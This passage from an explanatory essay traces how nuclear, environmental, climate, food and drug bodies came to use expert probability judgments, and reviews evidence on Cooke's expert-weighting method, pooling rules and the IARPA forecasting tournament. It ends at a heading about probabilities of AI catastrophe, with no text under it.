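Defenders of the estimates reply, fairly, that Rasmussen's team studied two American plants with a very different design from Chernobyl's, and analyzed mainly failures inside a plant running at full power. But this means the famous number left out most of the danger from events such as the tsunami that destroyed the Fukushima reactors, and probably few people who heard the comparison with poker knew that. Later studies have added earthquakes, floods and fires.

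The American record alone is more favorable to the estimates but less informative. Since Three Mile Island, US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. That is strong evidence against a rate as high as one in 500 reactor-years, which would have produced about nine meltdowns. But zero meltdowns is the most likely result whether the true rate is one in 17,000 or one in 100,000, so the record can't show which is closer. A 1984 NRC review acknowledged that nobody could validate the figures directly. It put the uncertainty in meltdown frequencies at about a factor of ten for failures inside the plant, and a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for outside events such as earthquakes.

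Robert Budnitz, a physicist who served on the Lewis review and later directed the NRC's research office, was more favorable in 2015, saying that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz knows the subject very well, but he spent much of his career developing the method. His claim about sequences is easier to check than his claim about frequencies, because engineers can compare the study's list of accident sequences with four decades of mishaps and near misses.

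### What the numbers decide today

The NRC set out its general policy on risk assessment in 1995, after its advisers complained that staff were using the method inconsistently. The policy statement calls for more use of the method in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and techniques allow. The method must also complement the deterministic rules and support defense in depth, the principle that a plant needs several layers of protection in case one fails. For example, a plant can't use the reliability of its pumps to argue that it doesn't need a containment building.

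Under the policy, risk figures can help to remove requirements that are stricter than necessary as well as to justify new ones, and much of the practical interest has been in removing them. Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, explains how a plant may use risk figures to support a change to the terms of its license, such as permission to keep a backup generator out of service longer for repairs. The NRC will generally consider a change that raises the yearly probability of core damage by less than one in a million. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the plant must also show that its total yearly probability of core damage is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. Any change must also preserve defense in depth and adequate safety margins.

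These limits are finer than the uncertainty in the totals, which can be a factor of ten. The practice is still defensible, because under the guide a change is judged mainly by the difference it makes. Errors elsewhere in the model affect the figures before and after the change alike, so they largely cancel. But errors in modeling the part of the plant being changed do not, so if the analyst has misjudged how often the backup generator fails, or what else would fail with it, the estimated increase will be wrong too.

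According to Bartel, the NRC has moved to risk-informed rules gradually, and many regulations still rest on deterministic requirements that it can't quickly replace. The agency uses expert probabilities mostly where data are lacking. In 1996 it had no formal guidance on expert elicitation outside the waste program. It now has a general guide for staff, Xing and Morrow's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024).

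## How did environmental, climate, food and drug bodies take up expert probabilities?

Nuclear regulators wanted expert probabilities for accidents that had almost never happened. Environmental, food and drug bodies usually have data, but the data don't fully answer their questions. A study may link dirty air to early deaths without proving that the air caused them, and a small trial may suggest that a drug works without showing how well. Public agencies have mostly used experts' probabilities to describe this uncertainty and have seldom based rules on them. Drug companies use them more directly, to decide where to spend money.

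### Deaths from fine particles

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first asked experts for probabilities in the late 1970s. The Clean Air Act requires air-quality standards that protect health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the agency's air office thought probabilities would help it judge that margin. Its first attempt, on ozone, had no formal protocol, and many scientists were skeptical. In the 1980s, outside scientists favorably reviewed a more careful study of how lead lowers children's IQ. According to EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), the agency did not base any regulation on these early results.

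Outsiders pushed EPA toward its best-known expert elicitation study, which was about deaths from fine particles. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometers wide and come from engines, power plants and fires. Preventing the deaths they cause accounted for 85% to 95% of the dollar benefits in EPA's main reviews of the Clean Air Act. In 2002 the National Research Council urged the agency to put probability distributions on such figures, using experts where data were limited or conflicting. A year later the White House budget office told agencies to analyze uncertainty formally for any rule with an annual economic effect of $1 billion or more, and it suggested elicitation for filling gaps. Some of the budget office's analysts joined EPA's study.

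EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the resulting study. After a pilot with five experts, a consulting firm interviewed twelve nominated by other scientists: eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and a specialist in medicine. Each interview lasted about eight hours. The interviewers mainly asked by what percentage yearly adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average level of fine particles fell by one microgram per cubic meter. The experts later met to discuss everyone's answers, which the organizers showed without names, and four of them then changed their answers.

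Their median answers ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%. The experts differed more sharply on whether fine particles cause deaths at all. Ten put the probability at 90% or higher, one at 70% and one at 35%. Suppose two experts agree that the reduction would be 1% if the particles do cause deaths. The one who is 35% sure that they do expects a reduction of 0.35%, while the one who is 99% sure expects 0.99%.

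Most of the experts' ranges were wider than the margins of error in the leading studies, as one would hope. A study's margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled. It leaves out the possibility that something else about polluted cities is killing people.

EPA (2006) used the answers in its cost-benefit analysis of a stricter daily limit on fine particles. It set them beside an estimate from an American Cancer Society study that had followed a large group of people over time:

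| Basis for the estimate | Deaths avoided in 2020 | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| American Cancer Society study | 2,500 | $17 billion |
| Expert with the lowest average | 1,200 | $9 billion |
| Expert with the highest average | 13,000 | $76 billion |

The limit would cost an estimated $5.4 billion a year, less than every expert's average estimate of its benefits. But the lowest expert's range went down to $0.8 billion, which left some chance that the limit would cost more than it was worth. The gap between $9 billion and $76 billion makes the panel look more divided than it was, because eleven of the twelve experts expected the limit to prevent at least 4,500 deaths, well above the figure from the cancer society's study.

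The analysis could not legally change the limit, because the Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering costs when it sets the standard. It was meant to inform the public and the states, which decide how to meet the standard. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2006 that EPA had thought the estimates in its draft analysis too uncertain to put in the executive summary. The final version did include them there, and EPA used the experts' answers again when it tightened its ozone standard.

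### A white paper and a reversal

In 2005 the EPA set up a task force on elicitation, which circulated a draft in 2009 and finished its white paper in 2011. The paper sets minimum conditions for calling something an elicitation. The question must be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer, the interviewers must follow a formal protocol and share the evidence with the experts, and the answers must be numbers. Experts should judge only the science and leave value judgments to officials. The paper calls these "good practices", not official guidelines or policy, because the agency had not formally consulted outside groups.

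The paper also records an objection from the American Bar Association, which warned in 2003 that expert guesses risk creating a "false sense of precision" where the science is too uncertain to support a probability distribution.

EPA used the same phrase to criticize its own past work in January 2026. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its single figures had made the public too confident. It also objected to multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, because a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert, and it considered the health effects of pollution especially uncertain where the air is already clean. EPA said it would resume the valuations once its models meet "rigorous" standards. A spokesperson told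 Axios that the agency still considers health effects (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

The point about averages per ton is fair, and asking experts about mortality does not address it. But the complaint about single figures does not apply to the 2006 analysis, which gave a range and showed how it depended on the expert. At that time, only one of the twelve experts included in his estimate a threshold below which particles do no harm.

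Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA used the elicitation in dozens of analyses and that scientific reviewers repeatedly endorsed its treatment of uncertainty. Bryan Hubbell once ran the agency's benefits work and sat on the elicitation task force, so he is defending his own record. But readers can easily check their best argument, which is that costs are uncertain too and EPA still puts dollar figures on them. The turbine analysis reports net savings of $34 million to $87 million over eight years but puts no dollar value on health effects. Part of those savings comes from turbines that use less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides than the less efficient ones companies would otherwise have built.

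Leaving a benefit out of a dollar total has the same effect as valuing it at exactly zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) accepts that EPA used to exaggerate these benefits but argues that leaving them out of the analysis can't be the solution.

### Morgan's warnings

Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of six outside reviewers of the fine-particle study (Mansfield and Patil, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, 2006). He had been eliciting probabilities from scientists since the 1980s. In his review of the field, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he calls the method a valuable addition to other evidence but warns against several misuses.

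One misuse of expert elicitation is to save money on research. Morgan says in his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that elicitation is no "low cost alternative to doing the needed science", and the rules on nuclear waste make the same point. Another misuse is to ask experts questions that nobody knows enough to answer. An epidemiologist asked about fine particles can draw on decades of studies, but no one has a comparable basis for predicting, say, which countries will be allies in 2080. An interviewer could still get a neat probability curve from a historian, and nothing in the curve would show that it was worthless.

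Morgan also thought that analysts were often too quick to average experts who disagree about how the world works. He preferred to run the analysis once for each expert and see whether the disagreement changed the decision. EPA's expert-by-expert results made this possible, and for the 2006 limit the disagreement mostly did not change the decision.

The main alternative is Cooke's method of weighting experts by their scores on test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite checks of the method on 33 professional studies carried out after 2006, and its use throughout a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Scoring can expose the overconfidence that worried Morgan. It helps less on subjects without known answers, because good test questions are hard to write for them.

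Morgan strongly objected to using words instead of numbers. He asked members of EPA's Science Advisory Board what probability they attached to "likely" in a statement that a substance causes cancer. The lowest probability they thought the word could cover varied among members by a factor of about 10,000.

### The climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, tried to keep using words for probability but give them fixed meanings, as Kent had at the CIA. In 2000 the scientists Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance for its next report. They argued that if the experts writing it did not say how probable their findings were, less qualified people would guess. Their scale had five levels of confidence, each with a numerical range. The group writing on physical science preferred a scale of likelihood,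 so the 2001 report used both scales.

A second guidance note, in 2005, explained the difference between likelihood and confidence but still expressed confidence as odds, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 chances in 10 of being correct. In 2010, after errors were found in the panel's 2007 report, a committee of the world's science academies reviewed the panel's work and found that some authors had given "high confidence" to vague statements with little evidence behind them. A third note that year removed the numbers from the confidence scale and based confidence on the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. Authors still used that note for the reports of 2021 to 2023.

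The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, adapted the IPCC's likelihood terms in 2018:

| IPCC term | IPCC range | EFSA term | EFSA range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
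| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 10–33% |

The IPCC and EFSA scales continue downward in the same way. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event it calls "likely" may be almost certain. EFSA's ranges don't overlap. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55–80%, so the word has a different meaning in each of the three systems.

EPA's white paper lists the IPCC as a leading user of elicitation, but the likelihood terms in IPCC reports usually come from discussion among each chapter's authors rather than from separate interviews. In the best-known example, the IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Governments cite these terms in negotiations, but no treaty or rule turns a given likelihood into a required cut in emissions.

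The panel has refused to give probabilities for future emissions, which are a large part of the problem. Schneider complained that without them policymakers would have to guess which scenarios to take seriously. The panel sided with Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios and argued that emissions depend on political and social choices, and that a probability for those choices would not be comparable with one for the behavior of the atmosphere.

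Experiments have shown that defining a probability term does not ensure that people read it as defined. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they thought were intended. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions helped little, but printing the range beside the term in each sentence helped more. A larger study in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same pattern and showed that readers' interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Adding the ranges would be easy, yet IPCC reports still mostly print the words alone and define them in a footnote or box.

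### Plants, pests and food

In 2014 EFSA published detailed guidance on elicitation, which offers three ways of combining experts' judgments. In the Sheffield method, experts first write down their own judgments, then discuss them with a trained facilitator and agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing them. The second is Cooke's scoring method. In the third, Delphi, experts answer in writing, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds.

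The guidance leaves the choice to the organizers of each study, and there is little evidence to help them. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* was published in 2021 for the bodies that assess whether medical treatments are worth using. It found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support, even after the research team had run its own experiments. It still recommends a standard procedure, which includes choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject rather than of probability theory, and asking them about things they could observe.

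Since 2018 EFSA has also expected its scientists to state how uncertain their conclusions are, using probabilities where possible. For example, when a country asks to export live plants that the European Union has banned as high-risk until they are assessed, the European Commission asks EFSA how likely the plants are to carry particular pests. Inspection records are often thin, so the scientists judge how many plants in every 10,000 would arrive free of each pest and how sure they are. If they are 95% sure that at least 9,900 would, a shipment of a million plants could contain up to 10,000 infested ones. The Commission and member states decide whether that is acceptable.

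A full elicitation can take months, so for routine questions EFSA allows a shorter version in which the scientists writing the opinion also supply the judgments. This version loses some of the independence that made the longer procedure credible.

### Before a large drug trial

Drug companies face a decision much like that of Grayson's oil operators. A final-stage trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the evidence for starting it may be one small study. Planners traditionally calculate the trial's power, which is the chance that it will succeed if the drug works as well as they hope, but this leaves out the chance that the drug works less well. In 2005, Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues proposed a measure called assurance, which averages the trial's chance of success over the range of effects experts believe the drug might have.

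Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of success if the drug has its hoped-for effect, about 37% if it has half that effect, and 2.5%, by luck, if it has none. Experts give these three cases probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The assurance is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.025, or about 48%. If the trial costs $150 million and success is worth $400 million, the company's expected gain is about $40 million. It would be $210 million if the chance of success were 90%. More skeptical experts might give the three cases probabilities of 25%, 15% and 60%. The assurance would then be about 30%, and the company would have an expected loss of about $30 million.

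GSK, a British drug company, made this a regular part of its planning in the 2010s. It used the Sheffield method to obtain experts' beliefs about a drug's effect before a trial, and managers used the resulting assurance to decide whether to go ahead and how to design the study. GSK statisticians Nigel Dallow, Nicky Best and Timothy Montague described the practice in 2018.

The people who know a drug best have often spent years on it and want it to go forward, which may bias their estimates. Outside experts help, if the company can share its data with them. In 2022, statisticians at Novartis, a Swiss company, proposed another check, starting from the past success rates of similar drugs and adjusting for the evidence on this one. But that requires choosing which drugs count as similar.

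Regulators generally judge a finished trial on its own data, so a company's overoptimistic estimate mostly hurts the company. Patients and competitors have little reason to dispute the estimate, unlike people affected by an air-quality rule. Trials also end within a few years with a clear result, so a firm that runs dozens of them can check its calibration, although companies have published few such checks.

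## Which procedures earned trust, and do they make estimates more accurate?

GSK learns within a few years whether a drug trial succeeded, while the NRC may wait decades for a meltdown, yet both still use experts' probabilities. Across the main cases, being able to check the numbers does not seem to have decided which ones lasted:

| Case | Sponsor | Procedure | Feedback on accuracy | What became of the numbers |
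|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wells and drug trials | Company managers | Interviews with specialists, then a decision calculation | Clear results within years, few published checks | Still in use, unevenly |
| Searches for wrecks | US Navy | Weighted scenarios, with updates after each failed search | Searchers usually find the wreck | Spread to the Coast Guard and air-crash searches |
| Intelligence percentages, 1976 | Defense Intelligence Agency | A percentage on each major judgment | Possible within months, but tracking was poor | Gone by about 1979 |
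| Intelligence prediction market, 2010 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Staff traded contracts on events | Exact scores | Closed in 2020 |
| Intelligence word scale, 2015 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | A percentage range for each term | Rough scores, by range | Still in force |
| Reactor accidents | AEC, then NRC | Fault trees and expert panels | Almost none for meltdowns | NRC partly disowned them in 1979, then revived the method |
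| Deaths from fine particles | EPA | Separate interviews with twelve experts | None | In use for years; EPA stopped putting dollar values on these deaths in 2026 |
| Climate findings | IPCC | Authors agree on a term with a fixed range | Slow | Still in use |
| Food and plant risks | EFSA | Group elicitation, or a short version by staff scientists | Some, from inspections | Standard practice since 2018 |

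The prediction market closed even though it had some of the best feedback of the nine cases. Reactor estimates get almost no feedback but are still used to help decide what a plant may do, so something other than a record of accuracy must have kept them in use.

### What the lasting cases have in common

Six features recur in cases where judgmental probabilities stayed in use. Experts judged well-defined events, such as damage to a reactor core, and usually split a hard question into simpler ones. They wrote down their reasons, and the published results showed where they disagreed. Outsiders reviewed the work. Officials treated the result as one input among several, as the NRC does alongside its older engineering rules.

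These features would plausibly build trust, because a reader who doubts a total can look for the part that seems wrong, and an official who dislikes a number can still accept a decision that doesn't depend on it alone. But nine cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, and some cases don't fit the pattern. The CIA's 1969 trial on the Sino-Soviet border split the question into parts, recorded the analysts' reasons and showed where they disagreed, but the method didn't spread. The climate panel's likelihood terms have lasted for more than two decades, though they usually aren't based on separate interviews or a calculation.

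The NRC's ten-step procedure and EPA's interviews with twelve experts both came after outside scientists had pressed the agencies to treat uncertainty more seriously. An elaborate procedure may therefore mean only that an agency already needed a number and had to defend it.

### Sponsors, laws and accidents

Several of these efforts began because they had a strong sponsor, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages faded once their main supporters left office. But the 2015 word scale has survived several directors of national intelligence, presumably because it is part of a directive that binds every analyst.

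Legal duties also matter. The White House budget office's 2003 instruction on uncertainty gave EPA a reason to ask experts for probabilities. But no law requires oil companies to ask their geologists for probabilities, and the law can also limit how an agency uses numbers, as the Clean Air Act did with EPA's cost-benefit figures.

The accident at Three Mile Island restored trust in the Reactor Safety Study's method, partly because it fitted the study's ranking of dangers. If a large pipe had suddenly broken instead, the method might have remained discredited. But a disaster isn't enough by itself. After misjudging Iraq's weapons, the intelligence agencies took ten years to attach percentages to their words for likelihood. Nor is a disaster always necessary, since EFSA adopted probabilities without any comparable shock.

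The historian Theodore Porter offers a more general explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgment. An official whose authority is secure can simply decide, but one who faces hostile legislators, courts and rival agencies needs decisions that seem to follow from rules, regardless of who applies them. His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbors. The Corps developed strict cost-benefit rules in the mid-twentieth century, while power companies, railroads and other federal agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they kept more discretion because their prestige protected them.

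Reactor regulation fits this account well. The AEC promised its study after a senator demanded to see an unpublished one, and the NRC made its procedures more formal after each round of criticism. The account also helps explain why Kent's colleagues could resist numbers, since they wrote in secret for few readers and rarely had to defend a phrase in public.

Other cases fit less well. Oil companies and the Navy had no hostile audience and used probabilities to decide where to drill or search. The intelligence agencies did have one, since Congress was investigating them in the mid-1970s, but their experiments with percentages had faded by the end of the decade. Judgmental probabilities also protect officials poorly. The numbers Porter describes protect them by looking impersonal, but a probability that comes from "Expert C" leads people to ask why they should trust Expert C. The procedure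 around the numbers, including nominations, training and outside reviewers, probably protected the NRC and EPA better than the numbers did.

If Porter is even partly right, an agency can adopt probabilities for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy, so evidence of accuracy has to come from elsewhere. Much of it comes from two research programs.

### Roger Cooke's method

In Cooke's method, each expert answers the questions that the sponsor cares about and also test questions, called seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Seed questions must come from the expert's own field, because skill on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict skill there. For example, a seed question in one study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer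 was 200.

For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains how two scores turn these answers into weights.

The calibration score depends on where the true answers fall. Suppose that two dam engineers each answer 20 seed questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Engineer A | Engineer B |
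|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the engineer's probabilities were right. Let p be the expected share of answers in each row (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and s the observed share. The mismatch is 2 × 20 × the sum of s × ln(s/p), and the analyst finds its probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Engineer A has a mismatch of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83. Engineer B has a mismatch of 12.4 and a score of 0.006, because eight true answers fell outside the engineer's ranges when only about two should have.

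The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over all plausible values. Suppose a quantity could lie between 0 and 100. Engineer A gives 20, 40 and 60 as the three values, and engineer B gives 35, 40 and 45. The score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the bands, where p is the probability the expert assigns to a band and r is the share of the whole interval that the band covers. A scores 0.56 and B scores 1.76.

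An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If all their answers looked like these, Engineer A would get 0.83 × 0.56 = 0.46 and Engineer B about 0.01, so A would have 98% of the weight. B's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, but this only triples B's information score, while B's calibration score is more than 100 times lower. Cooke wanted calibration to count for more because anyone can give narrow ranges.

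Experts below a certain calibration score get no weight. The analyst sets this cut-off at the level that gives the combined experts the best score on the seed questions. Over many questions, experts can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe, so the rule discourages gaming much as the Brier score does.

Cooke also wanted people to accept the result. The parties agree on the method before anyone knows what it will produce, and anyone who later rejects the result must show that the method violated a scientific principle. Study reports name the experts, though published versions don't reveal who gave which answer.

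### Does weighting experts work?

In 27 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, the weighted combination scored better than both a simple average of the experts' distributions and the best single expert. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert. The simple average scored best in only one panel. This was an easy test, however, because the review used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results.

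The answers to the sponsor's own questions rarely become known, so researchers use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Weighting beat the simple average in 26 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and weighting did better in 42.

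The weighted combinations did better overall because their ranges were narrower. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, slightly worse than the simple average's 0.54. But in Colson and Cooke's tests they had about twice the information score, which roughly means their ranges were half as wide. A sponsor who cares most about avoiding surprises might reasonably prefer the simple average.

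There is also good evidence that some experts are better than others at giving ranges. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. About three quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard test of calibration, so trusting an expert's ranges without checking them is usually a mistake.

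For single best guesses, weighting experts matters less than asking them for ranges. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle values, the errors were typically 65% larger than with the weighted combination of full distributions and 46% larger than with the unweighted one. The unweighted combination's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the weighted combination's (1.65 divided by 1.46 is about 1.13), even though the weights had been set using the same questions. On the ground-beef question, the 48 experts' middle values averaged 533, while the middle values of both combinations were close to the true value of 200.

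Critics have found weaker results. Robert Clemen tested 14 studies by leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights based on the others. Weighting did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40.

Cooke replies that this test is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined probability of 0.5. If we leave out one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined probability of tails drops to 0.32. We then test that figure on the tail we left out. Leaving out a head lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way.

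The reply is sound, but the main tests still come from the method's inventor and his collaborators, and they measure success with the same two scores that set the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues instead measured the distance between the middle value and the truth, and the weighted combination came closer in 74% of 75 million test predictions. All of those predictions came from a few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

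The weights given to experts can also be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Policymakers should worry if dropping three questions can change whose opinion decides the answer.

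Weighting depends heavily on the seed questions. A study of space debris used questions about how many particles had entered orbit in particular past years, which the experts turned out not to know. Weighting also can't make up for a weak panel. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert did badly, and so did every combination of their judgments.

The procedure that is easier to accept can be less accurate. A joint European and American program on the consequences of nuclear accidents weighted its experts equally, so that different interests would have an equal say. For its panel on how radioactive particles settle on dry surfaces, equal weighting had a calibration score of 0.001 on the seed questions, against 0.52 for Cooke's weights. Cooke and Goossens report that sponsors ask whether they really mean to "score these experts like school children", although the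 experts themselves mostly approve. Cooke's method also takes one to three months and requires an analyst who understands the statistics.

### Pooling rules

Some common rules for combining experts' answers are bad. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, a range to which each expert gives at most a 10% chance. Averaging their probabilities gives each of the original ranges at least a 45% chance. According to Colson and Cooke, combinations that averaged the ends of ranges failed a calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

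For a single rare event, the method used to average experts' probabilities can change the answer several times over. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives a tenfold increase in the odds the same weight as a tenfold decrease, is about 1%. If the second expert says one in a million instead, the ordinary average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.03%. A single high estimate can therefore dominate the ordinary average, while the geometric mean is more sensitive to an extremely low one. Tests can't easily settle which method is better for rare events, because so few of them occur.

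For more common events, there is evidence that the pooled probability should often be more extreme than the average forecast. Suppose ten forecasters each say 70%, and each knows something the others don't. Together they have much more evidence than any one of them, so the group should be more than 70% sure. One simple formula squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. But if all ten got their information from the same newspaper, the pooled probability should stay at 70%, and the formula's answer is too high.

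### The forecasting tournament

A formula of this kind played a large part in a forecasting tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) held from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities on questions the intelligence agencies chose. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's prime minister, would leave office before January 2012. IARPA evaluated the teams by their Brier scores.

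The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Tetlock had earlier collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they struggled to beat simple statistical models. For the tournament, the project recruited thousands of volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and ran experiments with them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions.

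The project assigned people at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and argued about their reasons on a website. After the first year, the project named the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve.

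The second-year Brier scores, converted to the scale from 0 to 1, show how each group did at different stages of a question's life:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

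In a question's first week, untrained people working alone scored little better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Teamwork helped more than training. Training had a small benefit overall, but in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Because the assignment was random, these comparisons are stronger evidence than anything in the history of the agencies.

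The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret. The forecasters chosen for scoring in the top 2% did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as we would expect if they had mostly been lucky. But the project also gave them strong teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same encouragement. Another analysis of the tournament, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), found that skill was consistent over time and that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it.

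Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and better working conditions with improving accuracy by about 10% each. The pooling formula that made averages more extreme improved accuracy by 35% over simple averaging, more than any measure aimed at the forecasters. The project's best combination beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60% and rival teams by 40%.

Even good forecasters were sometimes surprised. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which matched how often such clashes had happened, and sensibly lowered their estimates as months passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams scored worse on the question than untrained people working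 alone.

The tournament's main limitation is the kind of question it used. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and a judge could check each outcome. Mellers and colleagues tested calibration by sorting forecasts into groups about five percentage points wide, which is too wide to show whether a forecast of 0.1% should have been 1%. A 2022 tournament on existential risk used similar forecasters, but its main questions ran to 2100.

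### Features that improve accuracy

According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, experts can learn to give good probabilities, but they need relevant information, regular feedback and a familiar way of expressing uncertainty. Weather forecasters have all three. Feedback doesn't help people who ignore it, however. Blackjack dealers, for example, see thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up.

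Feedback can also mislead people who act on their forecasts. A waiter who expects a poor tip may give poor service and then get a poor tip. If regulators order repairs at the plant they consider most dangerous and no accident follows, they can't tell whether the repairs prevented one or the plant was safe all along.

Decomposition has surprisingly weak support, given how many of the lasting procedures include it. Wright and colleagues conclude that it makes people's probabilities more consistent with one another, but in their experiments, forecasts built up from the parts were no better calibrated than direct ones. Errors in the parts can also multiply, so an expert who overstates each of five linked probabilities by 50% will get a product 7.6 times too high. For the NRC, decomposition was most useful for showing engineers what to fix.

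Training, teamwork, pooling estimates, and choosing or weighting people by their past scores have all improved accuracy, but this can be measured only for well-defined events whose outcomes are known. The evidence that writing down reasons improves accuracy is thinner. Team members who posted more comments in the tournament were somewhat more accurate, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Independent review, showing disagreement, and using estimates as one input among several have helped make the estimates acceptable. They may also improve accuracy, since reviewers can catch mistakes, but the cases here are evidence only of acceptance.

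For a panel that estimates the probability of meltdowns, scores on seed questions are therefore the closest thing to evidence of accuracy. When even those are unavailable, Wright and colleagues think an analyst can only make sure that the experts' probabilities are consistent with one another.

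## Where do probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

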